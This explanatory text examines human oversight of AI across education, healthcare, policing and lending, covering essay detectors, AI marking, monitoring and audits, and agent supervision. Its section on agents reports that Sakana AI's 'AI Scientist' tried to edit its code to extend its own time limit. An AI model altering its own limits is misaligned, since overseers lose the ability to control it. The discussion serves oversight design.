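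Evidence is mixed on whether AI tutors are good enough to work unsupervised. In summer 2026, *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutoring. The AI tutors planned and taught the lessons themselves, and their students made gains equivalent to those of students with human tutors. But Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026) reports that maths teaching with AI was largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Adults preparing for an exam may also need less encouragement than young teenagers who are bored.

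The British government wants AI tutoring tools to be available to England's schools by the end of 2027 and says they could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. It has not made clear how involved human tutors will be, according to Chantler-Hicks (2026) in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Many universities run students' essays through software that estimates how much of the text a language model wrote. The lecturer sees a percentage and perhaps some highlighted passages. Unlike a plagiarism report, which links to the source a student may have copied, this result gives the lecturer no source to compare with the essay.

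Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and the detector catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It flags 80 AI-written essays and 18 honest ones:

100 × 0.80 + 900 × 0.02 = 80 + 18 = 98

Of the 98 flags, 18 (about 18 per cent) are false, although the detector wrongly flags only 2 per cent of honest essays. It also misses 20 AI-written essays, which no reviewer will see unless a lecturer independently suspects them.

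Universities commonly decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct need only be more likely than not. In the example, a flagged essay is about 82 per cent likely to be AI-written. A panel relying on the flag alone could therefore appear to meet the standard in all 98 cases while punishing 18 innocent students.

But a real panel cannot know that the figure is 82 per cent, because it does not know how many students used AI. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 16 of them and about 20 essays by honest students, so most of the accused would be innocent. The average error rate can also hide differences between students. Suppose 100 of the 900 honest students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of their essays but only 1 per cent of the others. There are still 18 false flags in total,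 but 10 of them are for second-language writers.

*Catching the wrong students*, a 2026 opinion piece by Aformeziem, cites a Stanford study in which seven early detectors misclassified more than 61 per cent of essays by non-native English writers but almost none by native writers. Detectors have changed since then, so the figure is not a reliable guide to current ones. It is still a good reason for a university to ask for separate error rates for native and non-native writers before it relies on a detector.

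### Evidence beyond the flag

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, issued guidance on these cases in July 2025. The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university and tells decision-makers to weigh a detector's result against other evidence. They can:

- ask for notes, plans and earlier drafts;
- examine the file's metadata, and let the student respond to what they think it shows;
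- compare the essay with the student's earlier work;
- hold a viva, an oral examination on the content of the essay and how the student wrote it.

Drafts can be strong evidence without being conclusive. Suppose that 80 per cent of honest students can produce convincing drafts, and that 10 per cent of those who used AI can fake them. A panel that cleared everyone with convincing drafts would then clear about 14 of the 18 innocent students and eight guilty ones. About four of the 76 students left would be innocent, so the panel should not treat a lack of convincing drafts as proof of guilt either.

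Alongside the guidance, the OIA published six case summaries under the title *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). Five concerned students accused of using AI. The OIA upheld two of their complaints in full and one in part, helped settle another, and rejected the fifth. The cases show how panels go wrong but not how often, because people who complain to an ombudsman are not typical and the OIA says it receives few such complaints.

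In one of the upheld cases, Turnitin's detector flagged an international student's coursework. The university held a viva without sharing its evidence beforehand, and decided from the viva alone that the student had not written the work. So much time had passed that the student had trouble remembering the work, and the examiners asked about its subject but not how the student had produced it. The student had used Grammarly, a writing aid, believing the rules allowed it. Even a correct flag shows only that software helped to write the text, so the panel must also decide whether that help broke the rules.

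Another student told examiners in a viva that they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language. The panel, which had the full transcript, treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA also found that the university had not asked for drafts, as its own rules required, or considered whether the detector was less reliable for non-native speakers. But it accepted the panel's separate finding that the student had colluded.

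In a third case, an autistic student supplied planning notes and pointed out that the AI detector had wrongly flagged an earlier essay. The panel looked beyond the detector's result and compared the new essay with the student's other work, but it did not share all of that evidence, so the student could not explain the differences. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

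False references seem to be better evidence of AI use because a reviewer can check whether a source exists, but a student may have another explanation for them. The OIA describes a postgraduate who blamed such errors on poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university did not show why it found this unconvincing, and it agreed to reconsider. The OIA rejected a complaint from another student, who had told examiners that AI helped write the dissertation but had not declared this on the submission form.

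Some universities have stopped using detectors. Aformeziem lists UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026, and argues that British universities should follow. Aformeziem accepts that the alternatives, such as oral examinations and essays submitted in stages, take more staff time per student. In the example, one-hour panels for each of the 98 flagged students would take 98 hours, while 20-minute vivas for all 1,000 students would take about 333 hours.

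Universities that turn off their AI detectors still need to review essays, because lecturers will still suspect that AI wrote some of them. Those suspicions are sometimes wrong, and universities seldom measure how often. A detector may be most useful for prompting a conversation with the student before any formal accusation, provided that the lecturer is willing to drop the matter.

### Alerts from remote exams

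Remote-proctoring software monitors students through their webcams during online exams and flags events such as a second voice or a long look away from the screen. A reviewer can check each flag against the recording, but the recording may be ambiguous, since a student who looks away could be reading hidden notes or thinking.

The bigger danger is that nobody reviews the exam sessions that proctoring software flags. In 2021, ProctorU stopped selling software-only proctoring after finding that institutions reviewed only about 11 per cent of the sessions its software had flagged. If an exam has 200 students and the software flags ten one-minute clips per student, watching every clip once takes about 33 hours. An institution that doesn't have the time could set the software to flag fewer events, but it should not treat a flag nobody has reviewed as evidence.

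### Marks that AI proposes

A teacher who checks AI marking typically sees the pupil's answer, the marking scheme, a proposed mark and a comment, and can change the mark or the comment. Researchers usually measure the system by how closely its marks match a person's. But people also disagree with each other about marks, so perfect agreement with one teacher is not the right target.

*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) compared an AI system's marks with those of two instructors who independently marked the same five students' programming homework. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.77 between the two instructors, and 0.87 and 0.84 between the system and each instructor. A sample of only five students shows at most that the system can produce a first set of marks worth reviewing.

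Agreement can be much lower when the marking scheme leaves more to judgement. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers scored ten pieces of design work. On one criterion, their scores matched the AI's 20 per cent of the time, with a kappa of −0.026, slightly worse than chance. On another, they agreed with the AI half the time and with human teaching assistants 40 per cent of the time. A teacher reviewing work like this has no settled standard for deciding whether the AI's mark is wrong.

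An AI system can also consistently give too many marks. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) found that AI and official totals for physics olympiad papers rose and fell together, but in one of two sets of results the AI gave more marks overall in every comparison. This does little harm when examiners use the marks to rank candidates, as long as everyone benefits equally. It matters much more when the pass mark is fixed, because students who should have failed would pass.

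An AI system can give the right mark with the wrong explanation. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), independent reviewers checked AI marking of 3,851 handwritten answers. More than 90 per cent of the marks were within one point of the reviewer's. But when the reviewers also checked the comments and the use of the marking scheme, they rated 10.67 per cent of the evaluations, about 411, as incorrect. A teacher who checks only the marks would pass some incorrect comments on to students, who might be misled by them even when the mark is fair.

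*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a study in which a person and Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, marked the same 20 handwritten university exams. Any difference of half a mark or more on a question went to review. Twelve exams had no such difference. The other eight produced 19 reviewed answers, and the published breakdown implies that review changed the AI's mark in seven cases and the human's in eleven, and confirmed the human's in one. Five of the AI's seven wrong marks came from matching keywords. The human marker had been too strict, and the eleven corrections added 5.5 marks.

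A teacher who assumed that her own mark was always right would have wrongly overridden the AI in many of these cases. The method also requires a person to mark every paper first, so it improves accuracy but saves no marking time. It cannot find mistakes that the person and the AI both make.

Most teachers want AI marking because they are short of time. Checking the AI's marks on 150 scripts of ten answers each, at 30 seconds per answer, would take 12.5 hours, which may be little better than marking by hand. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) therefore proposes that the system flag uncertain or inconsistent marks while the instructor remains responsible for the final grade. A teacher could also review papers near a grade boundary, where one mark matters most, and a random sample of the rest to catch some of the system's confident errors.

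Students have also begun to question whether markers use AI. An MBA student told their university that a detector showed AI had partly written the feedback on their dissertation. The university said that its markers had used a template, not AI, and the OIA rejected the complaint.

### Warnings that a pupil may drop out

An early warning system uses attendance, marks and other records to estimate which pupils are likely to fail or leave. By the mid-2010s, just over half of American public high schools and an estimated 90 per cent of four-year colleges had one, according to surveys cited by Yang (2024), in *DMP_AI*. Purdue University's Course Signals showed students a green, amber or red light. *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes the central difficulty, that later predictions are more accurate but leave less time to help.

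An adviser, like the Dutch intelligence officers, has little way to check a prediction, but the adviser can find out why a pupil is struggling. A pupil who is failing maths may have the same score as one who stays at home to look after a sick parent, but they need different help.

Wisconsin's education department ran one of the best-studied systems from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 pieces of information to give schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did in response.

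*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of data from the state's Dropout Early Warning System. The system's scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about schools and districts, because high-risk pupils were concentrated in the same places. If that is right, more careful review of individual scores would have achieved little, and the money would have done more good as extra support for the schools with the most pupils at risk.

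*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment in which early warning systems reduced chronic absence and course failure. It also notes that a simple rule, such as a warning when average marks fall below a certain level, can serve the same purpose without machine learning. Teachers can check such a rule quickly and explain it to a parent.

Universities can now use language models to sort students' requests for help as well as to predict who will need it. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system that reads a student's message, assigns it a category and priority, and drafts a reply. A staff member sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer the case. If the student mentions not sleeping for a week and the summary leaves this out, the reviewer has no reason to move the case up the queue. Showing the original message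 beside the summary would fix this only if staff with dozens of cases waiting have time to read it.

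## Watching a system over time and stopping it

Suppose a hospital accepts that its scan-reading tool gets 2 per cent of cases wrong, and the error rate then doubles. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a week with the tool would encounter about two errors a week instead of one. The number varies from week to week, so she would have little reason to suspect that the tool had become less accurate. Only records from many radiologists over several months would show the change.

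A steady overall rate can also hide a fault that affects one group, as in the earlier example of a detector that wrongly flags second-language writers ten times as often as other students.

Some faults never produce an output that a reviewer would reject. If a marking system gives every essay one mark too many, each score may stay within the range examiners tolerate, and only the year group's average looks wrong.

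### From records to a decision

For each case, a system monitor needs to know the AI's output, the software version, the reviewer's decision and, if possible, what happened afterwards. Some outcomes become known late, such as a cancer diagnosed two years after screening, and some never do, such as what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released. Experts can re-examine a sample of cases with missing outcomes, but this shows only whether they would have reached the same answer.

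The monitor then compares the results with a baseline. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, describes oversight as a control loop, an idea from engineering in which someone measures performance, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. Because the AI Act sets no numerical targets, he expects deployers to choose acceptable ranges for measures such as the difference in approval rates between groups, and to revise those ranges with experience. An institution should choose its first range before the system goes live, because afterwards it could pick one wide enough to include bad results.

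Salgado-Criado also questions whether a person has to do this work, since a program with fixed limits can be more predictable than a badly trained operator. Software can compare a daily count with a limit, but finding out why the count has changed usually takes someone who knows the hospital. A useful first test is to run a stored set of old cases through the current software. If the answers differ, the software has changed, perhaps through an unannounced update. If they are the same, the monitor should look at the patients, the equipment and how staff record data.

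An institution that finds a fault can restrict the system to cases it still handles well, repair it or suspend it. Restriction suits a fault that affects only one scanner or one group of patients. A repaired system needs testing again, because retraining can reduce errors for one group and add them for another.

Suspending a system works only if staff can do the job without it. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent, so a programme that switched off a similar tool would need about 79 per cent more readings. If it no longer had enough radiologists to do them, switching off the AI would delay women's results.

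### How many cases an audit has to check

An auditor wants to know whether the scan tool's error rate has risen from the accepted 2 per cent to 4 per cent. She picks cases at random, including those in which the radiologist accepted the AI's answer, and asks experts to establish the right answer for each. She tolerates a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the rate is still 2 per cent (a one-sided 5 per cent test). She also wants an 80 per cent chance of raising the alarm if the rate is 4 per cent (80 per cent power). A standard approximation gives the number of cases she needs:

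n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the standard bell curve and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. The square roots measure the random variation in results at each error rate. An exact calculation gives a slightly larger sample, roughly 420. In that sample, she would expect about eight errors at the old rate and 17 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 14.

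At 20 checks a week, checking 390 cases takes nearly 20 weeks. If the tool handles 1,000 cases a week, it will make about 390 extra errors in that time. Detecting a smaller rise in the error rate, from 2 to 3 per cent, requires checking about 1,400 cases.

The auditor also needs enough cases from each group she wants to compare with the baseline. If one patient in ten belongs to a group, a random sample must include about 3,900 patients to contain 390 from that group. If she samples the group separately, she needs only the 390.

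Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If the auditor tests a new sample every month, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, an unchanged system has a 46 per cent chance of setting off at least one within a year. Factories deal with this with control charts, whose limits allow for repeated checks, and hospitals can use them too.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Overrides are much cheaper to count, because the software can log them automatically. But the override rate depends on both the AI and its reviewers. As before, e is the AI's error rate, h is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override. Then

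override rate = eh + (1 − e)f

The table starts from the reviewer in the earlier worked example and changes one or two of these values.

| | e | h | f | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 4% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| AI worse, reviewers less attentive | 10% | 32% | 4% | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| AI worse, reviewers unchanged | 10% | 60% | 4% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
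| AI unchanged, reviewers quicker to object | 5% | 60% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 8.6% |

In the second row, the AI makes twice as many errors and the reviewers catch a much smaller share of them, yet the override rate stays at 6.8 per cent. A manager watching only that figure would not notice that the errors reaching patients had nearly doubled. In the last two rows, the override rate rises by the same amount for opposite reasons, so one hospital needs to repair its software while the other needs to talk to its reviewers.

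A monitor can tell these situations apart by having experts check random samples of both accepted and overridden outputs. A sudden change in the override rate is still a good reason to start checking.

### A fault found quickly and a fault found late

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis warning model made by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. The hospital's clinical AI governance committee made the decision. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the usual link between fever and bacterial infection, and the model was raising false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

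The same model also had a less visible weakness, which Wong and colleagues (2021) found by checking its scores for 38,455 stays at the hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. It scored 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model when these results appeared. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

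Staff notice frequent false alerts because they interrupt work, but nothing alerts staff when the model misses a patient. To find missed cases, a hospital has to start with the patients who turned out to have sepsis and look back at their scores.

A fault in British software that calculated QRISK2 scores took longer to find. QRISK2 is a statistical formula, simpler than most current AI, that estimates a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke. Family doctors used it to help decide who should take preventive drugs. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a code-mapping error led to incorrect scores, and clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients again. A doctor who sees a risk of 8 per cent when the correct figure is 12 per cent has no obvious reason to doubt it. The supplier might have caught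 the error by entering invented patients with known scores after installing the software.

### The NHS clinical safety officer

England's National Health Service (NHS) assigns part of this work to a *clinical safety officer*, a clinician with training in digital safety. The NHS standards DCB0129, for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160, for the hospitals and other care organisations that use it, both rely on this role. They apply whether or not the software contains AI.

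Before a hospital introduces the head scan tool, its officer might bring doctors, nurses and technical staff together in a hazard workshop to work out how the tool could harm a patient. They record each possibility in a *hazard log*, along with its likely causes, the severity and probability of the harm, the measures that reduce the risk and the risk that remains. If the hazard is a missed bleed that waits at the bottom of the queue, the hospital might require a radiologist to open every emergency scan within an hour, whatever its score. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's tasks may also include evaluating the evidence that the organisation has reduced or accepted each risk.

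The officer then writes or reviews a *safety case*, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* traces the method to the nuclear industry. The organisation must show that it has understood and dealt with all the relevant risks, which takes more than passing a list of technical tests. The one-hour rule would need evidence such as waiting times from a trial period, including nights and weekends.

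The officer approves the report that summarises the safety case, and senior management authorises the system's use. A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own. A rule that works where a radiologist is on site all night could fail in a hospital that sends its night scans elsewhere.

DCB0160 also requires organisations to assess risks during use and after updates. If patients with bleeds keep waiting too long, the officer should raise the probability in the hazard log and ask for stronger controls or a suspension. The method is good at turning a vague worry into a risk that somebody has to manage. But staff cannot detect drift from a hazard log unless someone also collects outcomes, and the people in a workshop may not think of the fault that later occurs.

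Many organisations don't have the documents. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 reported a total of 14,747 digital tools in use. Among the tools for which organisations gave information on safety documents, 17.3 per cent had safety cases under both standards and 70.1 per cent had neither. These figures cover all digital tools, so the rate for AI could be better or worse. A tool without documents may still be safe, but the hospital would find it hard to show why.

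BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises a follow-up analysis from August 2026. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent safety officers each, and these officers often had other duties. The earlier survey found an average of 107 digital tools per trust. A full-time officer would therefore cover about 82 tools and have less than three working days a year for each.

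NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must "have regard to" the current versions of the two standards. That is a weaker duty than Oskrochi and colleagues describe when they call the standards mandatory. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can bind both NHS organisations and their IT suppliers. In 2025, safety officers, manufacturers and care providers told NHS England that the standards lacked rules on AI governance and needed stronger monitoring after a system goes live. Consultation on a revision was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

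### Hospital AI committees in the United States

American hospitals more often give this work to a committee. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, issued guidance on 17 September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry coalition. The two organizations recommend a governance body with the relevant expertise that reports to the hospital's board. They also recommend more monitoring for tools that are closer to decisions about patients' care.

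A committee can combine knowledge that one safety officer is unlikely to have. A doctor can judge the harm from missed cases, a data scientist can check whether the error rate has really changed, and a lawyer can find out whether the contract lets the hospital see the vendor's test results. But a committee that meets every two months is too slow for an emergency, so it should authorise someone to suspend a tool between meetings.

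*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) recommends checks before and after deployment, including asking vendors for data on bias, testing tools on local data and repeating bias audits regularly. Hospitals should also decide who is responsible for monitoring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. They can build their own monitoring systems or pay a vendor, which may be the company that supplies their electronic records. If that company also made the AI tool, the hospital would be relying on the company to report faults in its own product.

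Hospitals can also voluntarily and anonymously report AI safety events to independent organisations. One hospital might see a rare fault once and put it down to chance, while an organisation that receives the same report from 20 hospitals could warn the rest. Hospitals may be more willing to report mistakes if they don't risk bad publicity. However, voluntary reports can't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many hospitals saw it and didn't report it.

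CHAI intends hospitals to adapt the recommendations to their circumstances. This helps small hospitals, but it also lets hospitals with very different monitoring claim to follow the same guidance. The Joint Commission has since added a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it covers how an organisation uses AI and does not certify individual tools. A certificate is therefore not evidence that a particular sepsis model works.

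### What police forces and schools have instead

English police forces have no general equivalent of the clinical safety officer. The nearest thing to a hospital committee is the data ethics committee in the West Midlands, which has examined the local force's data projects since 2019 and publishes its advice. It can recommend changes, but the chief constable decides. The Metropolitan Police's records of live facial recognition are closer to performance monitoring, since they include the number of alerts and false alerts. These numbers can't show how many wanted people walked past the cameras without setting off an alert.

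Schools are even less equipped to monitor an AI system over time. A school's data protection officer checks whether it handles pupils' data lawfully, and its safeguarding lead deals with risks to children's welfare. Neither job includes checking whether an AI marking tool has become less accurate or treats second-language writers differently. A single school may also have too few pupils for the kind of audit described above. Exam boards are better placed, because they handle thousands of scripts and already use answers with agreed marks to check their human markers. They could check an AI marker in the same way.

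For most schools, the practical equivalent would be a shared service run by a local authority, a group of schools or the education ministry. It could pool results and warn every school at once. Wisconsin's education department had the data to do something like this for its dropout scores.

### When the system is an agent

The monitoring described so far assumes that a system produces one output per case. An AI agent instead receives a goal in ordinary language, makes a plan and carries it out in many steps, such as running code and editing files. If a task takes 20 steps and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance of completing the whole task without error is about 82 per cent, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects itself.

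*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society report, uses the term *goal-plan-execution gap* for the difference between what someone asks an agent to do and what it does. The agent can misunderstand the goal, choose an unsuitable plan or carry out a good plan badly. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists tested coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on tasks that resembled ordinary research. Because these were benchmark tasks and not routine laboratory work, the cases show how agents can fail but not how often they do.

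In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. Ryo, the lead researcher, called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An auditor who checked only final answers would have counted this run as a success, and the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with a less typical fly.

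Auditing an agent means checking how it reached its result, which can take longer than checking the result itself. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to work together to identify, among the American cities where presidents were born, the two farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is quicker but unreliable, because its account may be incomplete or wrong.

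A person who watches an agent while it works could catch mistakes earlier, but has to interpret the log as fast as the agent adds to it. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that matter for the task. Ryo used a graph of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move alternately when the fly walks, so he could quickly see if the agent had plotted the wrong data.

The graph would not reveal every fault. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses the two can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible. The laboratory team checked outputs and logs after the runs and did not watch the agents continuously, so the fieldwork offers little evidence on how well people supervise agents live.

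Passi and Singh's third practice, *steering*, takes place before the agent starts. A user can limit which files it may open, set a spending limit or require approval before it deletes anything. The user can also explain the method in detail, but this takes time and removes part of the reason for using an agent. The laboratory team argued over how much detail to include in its tests. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" to the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a brief one, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. A hospital or university that tests an agent with an expert's careful instructions may therefore get better results than its staff will get with hurried ones.

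Limits on an AI agent work only if the agent can't change them. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", which was supposed to finish experiments within a set time. When some ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the time limit. An institution should enforce such limits outside the files and accounts that the agent can alter.

Passi and Singh want institutions to decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, inspect its records and order it to repeat a task. They also want contracts to guarantee access to those records after an incident. They would count a seriously wrong method as an incident even if the final answer looked right. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. A hospital that suspends a scan-reading tool still has the original images, but one that stops an agent halfway through updating patients' records has to find every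 change and reverse the wrong ones.

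## The time, training and authority that oversight needs

A stop button or override is of little use to someone who has no time to look at the system's results, or who expects a reprimand for using it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions. They must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to see when and how to step in, control their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. An employer can bring about or prevent each of these conditions.

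*Power to intervene* depends on what happens after an override. A radiologist has it if the hospital lets their report stand when it differs from the tool's mark, and loses it if a manager routinely changes the report back. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that powerlessness also affects how people see their task. In its experiment, participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. These are perceptions, so the result does not show that powerless reviewers check less carefully.

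*Access to relevant knowledge* depends on whom the employer chooses and what it shows them. A university can give an admissions officer the whole application or only a score. The officer needs only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.

*Self-control* means being able to choose an action and carry it out. People can lose it when they are exhausted or bored, for example while supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles when almost nothing happens. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, the legal scholar Johann Laux recalls the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was streaming a television show. He does not excuse the driver, but asks why the company designed a job in which people got bored, and whether anyone checked that she had no phone. Employers influence self-control through shift length, breaks and the variety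 of the work.

An overseer can lack *fitting intentions* without any ill will. For example, a manager may have to invite only the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness. These duties may conflict when fairness means inviting someone with a lower score. The employer can separate the duties or make clear which comes first.

These conditions are based on argument rather than measurement, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not say how much of each is enough. An institution can at least work out how much time oversight needs.

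### Fifty cases a day or five hundred

A reviewer who works a seven-hour day has 8.4 minutes per case if she is assigned 50 cases, and about 50 seconds if she is assigned 500. In that time she has to open the file, read it, decide and record the decision.

If reading a file properly takes five minutes, one reviewer can read 84 in a seven-hour day. An institution with 500 cases a day would then need six reviewers. With only one, about five files in six would not get a proper reading.

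Time pressure also makes accepting an output easier than overriding it. Suppose a reviewer has seven hours for 500 cases and can accept an output with one click, but must write a five-minute report for each override. Each report uses the time available for about six other cases. If she overrides 20 outputs, the reports take 100 minutes and leave 40 seconds for each of the other 480 cases. Even a conscientious reviewer then has a reason to accept outputs she doubts, without anyone telling her to.

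*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes what people do when they are this short of time. Four small groups of specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, concentrating on borderline marks, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two methods might find more errors, but there is no reason to expect more errors in the enjoyable tests. The workshops explored what reviewers need from an interface, so they are weak evidence on which method works best.

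In the pathology experiment described earlier, experts relied more on AI advice under time pressure. Reviewers with heavy caseloads may therefore override the AI less often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, and the institution would then be paying for reviews that change almost no decisions.

### Targets and the fear of criticism

A reviewer who may have to explain her decisions has a reason to pay attention, but also a reason to avoid decisions that are hard to explain. Sterz and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that if overriding an output means filing a report, people may accept outputs they would otherwise reject, because they doubt they could justify the override.

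The court studies described earlier offer some evidence that the prospect of criticism makes judges more likely to agree with a recommendation, both before elections and when the recommendation can protect them from blame. Neither study involved reviewers who handle hundreds of cases a day, so they do not show how large the effect would be in an insurer's office.

A target can also discourage reviewers from overriding a system, even without any threat. Managers at UnitedHealth's subsidiary reportedly set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. A target for the number of overrides would be no better, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct outputs. To judge its reviewers, a hospital needs to know how often they were right.

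### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) give the full account in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. A shorter peer-reviewed paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, sets out the method and main results.

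In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which served as a measure of work performance. Each also received a loan of play money, worth real money at the end, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would perform or repay well:

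- the "generic" system used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans;
- the "fair" system used the same information without gender and nationality.

That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw the fair system's grades and 477 saw the generic system's. All of them earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

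The professionals followed both systems at the same, fairly low rate. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men. With the fair system they favoured neither, and with the generic system they discriminated against women. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences for a gender or nationality influenced their choices about as much with either system as without AI.

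Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Low agreement should not reassure an institution, because the result for women shows that reviewers can reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias if they do not reject the biased advice in particular. The warning did not solve the problem either, since people who knew that the generic system might discriminate followed it as often as others followed the fair one.

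The experiment was artificial. The professionals chose between strangers based on six characteristics, had no manager and earned nothing extra for being fair. A real bank can check an applicant's history and can be sued for discrimination.

### What employers want from reviewers

The evidence on employers comes from interviews with 13 volunteers after the experiment. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. One person in finance said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI systems.

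The interviews suggest an explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers did not vary the employer's instructions in the experiment and interviewed a small group of volunteers. But if the explanation is right, replacing one reviewer with another who has the same instructions would change little.

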